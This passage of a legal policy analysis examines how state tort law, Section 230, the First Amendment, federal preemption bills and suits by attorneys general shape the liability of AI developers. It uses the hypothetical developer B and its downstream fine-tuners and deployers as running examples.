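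The largest developers can rarely avoid a state's courts. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI bases jurisdiction on ChatGPT's millions of users in Florida and the revenue they bring in. It also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who lives in California and has reserved the right to object to jurisdiction. In *Garcia*, the founders of Character Technologies had to stay in the case because of their personal involvement in the app, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the mother who sued. An executive who might have to pay damages personally could want a precaution even if it would save the company less than it costs.

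### Whose law applies

A court that can hear the case must still choose which state's law to apply. Most courts start with the law of the state where the injury happened or the state most closely connected to the dispute. The Rhode Island statute would therefore usually cover a victim in Rhode Island, while a victim of the same program in Texas would have to rely on Texas law. B's terms of service may choose California law, but that choice would not normally bind the stranger, who never agreed to them.

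This limits what one state can achieve by raising damages. Suppose the harm B expects to cause is spread across the country in proportion to population. B would bear the whole loss in states with a new statute and would still bear 15% elsewhere.

| States with the statute | Share of US population | Part of the total loss B expects to bear | Worth $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 0.3% | 15.3% | No |
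| California | 12% | 25% | No |
| California, Texas and Florida | 28% | 39% | Not quite |
| Those three and New York | 34% | 44% | Yes |

Even California could not make B take the precaution by itself, and it could not make up the shortfall by punishing B for harm in other states. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not use punitive damages to penalise a carmaker for its sales practices in states where those practices were lawful.

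### When one state's rule changes the model everywhere

A state has more influence when it sets conditions for selling a model to its residents. The developer must then meet those conditions or lose all its sales in that state, even if little of the harm occurs there.

The Constitution limits the conditions a state can impose on outside businesses, because courts have long read Congress's power over interstate commerce as an implied restriction on the states. A state may not favour its own businesses over those from other states, but *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to challenge laws that treat both alike. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce very little of it, so farmers in other states bore almost all the cost of compliance. The Supreme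 Court still rejected the producers' challenge. It declined to treat state laws as almost automatically invalid because of their practical effects outside the state.

Most of the justices would still let courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The Court also distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. Rhode Island could probably require a safeguard in models that companies sell to its residents, but it would have a weaker case for controlling sales between B and a customer in Texas.

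If a state requires the $4 million precaution, B could apply it to every copy of the model, leave the state, or build a separate version with the precaution for $6 million a year.

| Situation | Precaution everywhere | Separate version | Leaving the state | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, where B earns $50 million a year | $4 million | $6 million | $50 million | Precaution everywhere |
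| Rhode Island, where B earns $1 million a year | $4 million | $6 million | $1 million | Leave |
| California, but the precaution loses B $10 million of sales elsewhere | $14 million | $6 million | $50 million | Separate version |

A change to the training data is expensive to confine to one state, so B would probably make it for everybody. But B can switch on a request filter only for customers in one place. Developers also sometimes withhold products from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models from users in the European Union, citing uncertainty about regulation there.

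Leaving Rhode Island would not end B's liability to people who live there. U could be in Texas and attack the stranger in Rhode Island, and the stranger could sue in California and ask the court to apply Rhode Island law. If B published the model's weights, it could exclude Rhode Island in its licence but could not keep copies out of the state.

### Section 230

B's oldest federal defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. But anyone who helps to create or develop the information also counts as a provider. B's model wrote the program at U's request, so B would have difficulty arguing that someone else provided all of it.

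The argument has some support in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), where a federal trial court refused to dismiss, on Section 230 grounds, a suit claiming that Meta's generative AI tools had helped advertisers make unlawful advertisements. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think Meta should have had immunity because the tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser has an unlawful purpose. That reasoning fits a blank template better than a model that writes most of the text. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the ruling came before any findings of fact and binds no other court. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection at that early stage.

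Losing an early ruling is now more expensive for a defendant. In August 2026, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of rulings that denied it Section 230 immunity (Nguyen, 2026). A developer in the same position would usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considered its immunity, and many would settle first.

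Section 230 may be more useful to other companies in the chain. Hugging Face could argue that F provided the weights on its site. D could argue that B's model and U together produced the program, although D's own settings may have contributed.

### Free speech

Developers also rely on the First Amendment, which limits liability for speech as well as direct censorship. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, published by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that broad liability would make developers restrict useful answers about medicines or home repairs. It cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

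In *Garcia*, Character Technologies and Google argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge said they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). That ruling only let the case continue, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

OpenAI has raised a free speech defense in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The plaintiffs have since amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. A developer can also win without a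 constitutional ruling. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to reject a claim over false statements by ChatGPT, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

The mushroom case helps B less than it helps OpenAI, because a program that damages computers does so when it runs, whether or not anyone reads it. FIRE itself accepts that an agent's actions may deserve different treatment from information.

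If the program is B's own content, Section 230 does not apply, but B could then defend the program as its own speech. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* describes an August 2026 ruling on social media feeds that casts doubt on this speech defence. The judge held that recommendations based on a user's own behaviour did not express the platform's views. The same month, a New Mexico court held that Section 230 did not protect Meta's algorithms. If courts take both approaches to AI models, B could lose both defences.

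### Presidents, agencies and Congress

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the defence that could change most. Congress can displace state law explicitly, or a court can find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. By December 2026, Congress had passed no general law displacing state rules on AI.

Congress came closest to barring state regulation of AI in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but finds that the pressure to centralise authority has continued.

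President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that a president cannot eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that the order does not itself override state laws. The task force must persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already does. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation, and EPIC disputes the commission's authority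 too.

Federal pressure can still weaken a state law before any court rules. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law. In May the state replaced it with a milder one based on notices, so the courts never decided whether federal law overrode the original.

On March 20, 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would stop states penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully, but would preserve laws of general application. Congress would have to clarify which provision covers the stranger's negligence claim against B over U's crime. If damages counted as a penalty, B would owe nothing for such crimes in any state, so liability would give it no reason to take precautions against them.

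### What the FRONTIER Act would leave standing

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is much narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. They had earlier published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year restriction on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

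Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic-risk regulation: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a court might read "new" as sparing obligations that existed before the federal law.

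Under the bill's savings clauses, states could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate deployers and users, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI. F would count as a developer because it trains a model, while D would not if it only deploys one.

In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let state laws stricter than the federal one remain in force. The table shows the likely effect of each version.

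| State rule | July text | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Stands | Stands |
| Rhode Island's strict liability bill | Probably stands, since it concerns damages | Probably stands |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Probably displaced | Stand where they are stricter |
| A new state audit of frontier developers | Displaced | Stands if it is stricter |

An AI-specific liability statute is therefore less secure than negligence law. Because it isn't a general law, it survives the July text only because damages fall outside the three areas, and a broader federal law could easily preempt it. Just Security warns that courts may also read an exception for "generally applicable" laws in ways Congress did not expect. California's AB 316, for example, changes what defendants can argue in ordinary lawsuits, but only when those lawsuits involve AI.

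Even negligence claims need clear protection from federal preemption. A 2025 paper from the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the proposed ban on states "regulating" AI would have blocked product liability and wrongful death suits, because the Supreme Court has treated such suits as a form of regulation. A savings clause, which preserves state-law claims, may not be enough to protect them. The federal statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) preserved common-law liability, but the Court still rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the claim conflicted with a federal plan to phase in different safety devices. If federal rules deliberately let B choose among several safeguards, B could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for its choice.

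The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally cover fine-tuned versions. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights but had no connection to B might fall outside it. Licensed auditors would have almost complete immunity, so the victims of a disaster could rarely sue an auditor who had approved B's safeguards.

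The November elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). They report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her changes. However, most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. Displacing state laws would therefore still take a bipartisan deal, as Jung (2026) argued before the election in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

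### Federal bills that would create liability

Some members of Congress want a national liability rule as well as, or instead of, a shield. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill's text describes product liability as a way of "incentivizing safety" and giving companies more certainty.

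Under the bill, a company that substantially modified a system would take on a developer's liability. F could therefore owe damages if turning B's general model into a programming assistant counted as a substantial modification. B could also be liable if its base model was defective. The bill would let states keep stronger protections.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft for a national AI framework includes similar product liability rules and would make deployers liable for substantial modifications. It would also repeal Section 230 and displace state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. B would then face fewer state safety rules but could be sued under the new federal liability rules.

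A federal claim would solve the problem shown in the population table, because the same rule would apply to every victim. If it raised B's expected share of the loss from 15% to 40% nationwide, B would take the $4 million precaution even if no state acted. But neither proposal has become law, and unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January.

### What attorneys general add

A state's attorney general can sue without waiting for a victim to prove what caused an injury. Consumer protection laws usually let the state seek a penalty for each violation and a court order to change the company's conduct. Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* in Tom's Hardware.

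Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman that same month. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability for a defective product, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law. Florida answered that it relied only on state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

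New Mexico's case against Meta shows how large a state's penalties can be. A jury found 75,000 violations, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million, and the court later added $567 million to repair the harm. Florida's maximum for a wilful violation is $10,000, so the same count there could cost up to $750 million.

Penalties on this scale could change B's decision. The precaution costs $4 million a year but saves B only $1.5 million in damages, a gap of $2.5 million. Suppose B also expected a 50% chance of a $500 million state penalty whenever the $1 billion harm occurred. Because the precaution cuts the yearly chance of that harm by one percentage point, it would save B another 1% × 50% × $500 million, or $2.5 million, just enough to make B willing to buy it. However, the stranger might receive none of the penalty. If the state's claim concerned misleading statements about safety, B could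 also avoid it by promising less.

The limits of one state's power are less clear when it seeks a court order. On September 28, Uthmeier asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He also asked that OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The request about minors concerns sales within the state, as California's pork rule does. The ban on new models would govern research done mainly outside Florida and affect customers everywhere, so OpenAI could argue that it goes well beyond what *Ross* allows. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards.

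States that act together have more leverage. Meta offered an $18 billion settlement over child safety, and only Florida and New Mexico rejected it, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Florida's governor and attorney general are Republicans, but their campaign puts them at odds with Trump, who wants light regulation, so the dispute is not purely partisan.

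### A foreign developer with nothing to seize

Suppose the base model comes from C, a Chinese company that publishes its weights and has no offices, customers or money in the United States. F fine-tunes the model, D sells the result, and the stranger again loses a computer network.

C could rely on *Nicastro* to argue that it offered the model worldwide and did not target Rhode Island. A federal procedural rule lets courts count a foreign company's contacts with the entire country, but only for claims under federal law, so it would not cover a state tort claim. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim and require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. If C ignored both the requirement and the suit, the stranger could win by default. To collect the money, the stranger would still have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which Chinese courts have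 seldom done.

State liability would therefore give C little reason to change its model, but it could still influence the American companies that provide the model to customers.

**F and D** are the easiest to reach. Both are in Texas, and a court can judge whether they tested the model. Product law may also make them liable for defects in C's model. Texas normally protects a seller that did not make the defective product, but not if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. Suppose C's model is free, a safer American one costs $200,000 a year, and using C's would add $300,000 to D's expected damages. D would pay for the American model unless it had almost no assets to lose.

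A host is a less certain target. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court let a woman pursue Amazon over an exploding laptop battery from a third-party seller, because Amazon had stored it, shipped it and taken the payment. The court also held that Section 230 did not bar the claim. But the Texas Supreme Court held in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021) that Amazon was not a seller under Texas law because it had never owned the product. In that case, a child had swallowed a battery and the Chinese seller could not be found. Amazon Bedrock runs models and charges for access, so it is more involved in what they do than a site that only stores files. A site like Hugging Face would have a stronger Section 230 defence, at least until someone warned it about a particular model and it kept offering the download.

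If U downloads the weights from a foreign site and runs them at home, there is no American host or deployer, so the stranger can sue only U.

### Fifty sets of rules

Supporters of state law can point out that Congress has discussed AI for years without giving victims a remedy, while an injured stranger can already sue in state court. States can also try different rules. Rhode Island can consider strict liability while Texas relies mainly on its attorney general, and one legislature's mistake does not commit the whole country. Tort law has long worked this way for cars and medicines sold nationwide. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an opponent of the June draft complaining that it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

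One objection is that if California's rule makes B's model refuse more medical questions everywhere, patients in Texas lose answers because of a law they had no vote on. Another is that differing state laws burden small companies more, since F needs almost as many lawyers as B to follow the rules of fifty states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

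These costs come more from regulatory statutes than from liability. If all fifty states require different audits or reporting forms, B has to do the work fifty times. State negligence rules usually require the same thing, reasonable care, so B can satisfy most of them by meeting the strictest. A real conflict would arise if one state held B liable for answering a question and another held it liable for refusing. Congress could resolve that conflict by setting a national rule for that question and leaving the stranger's other claims to the states.
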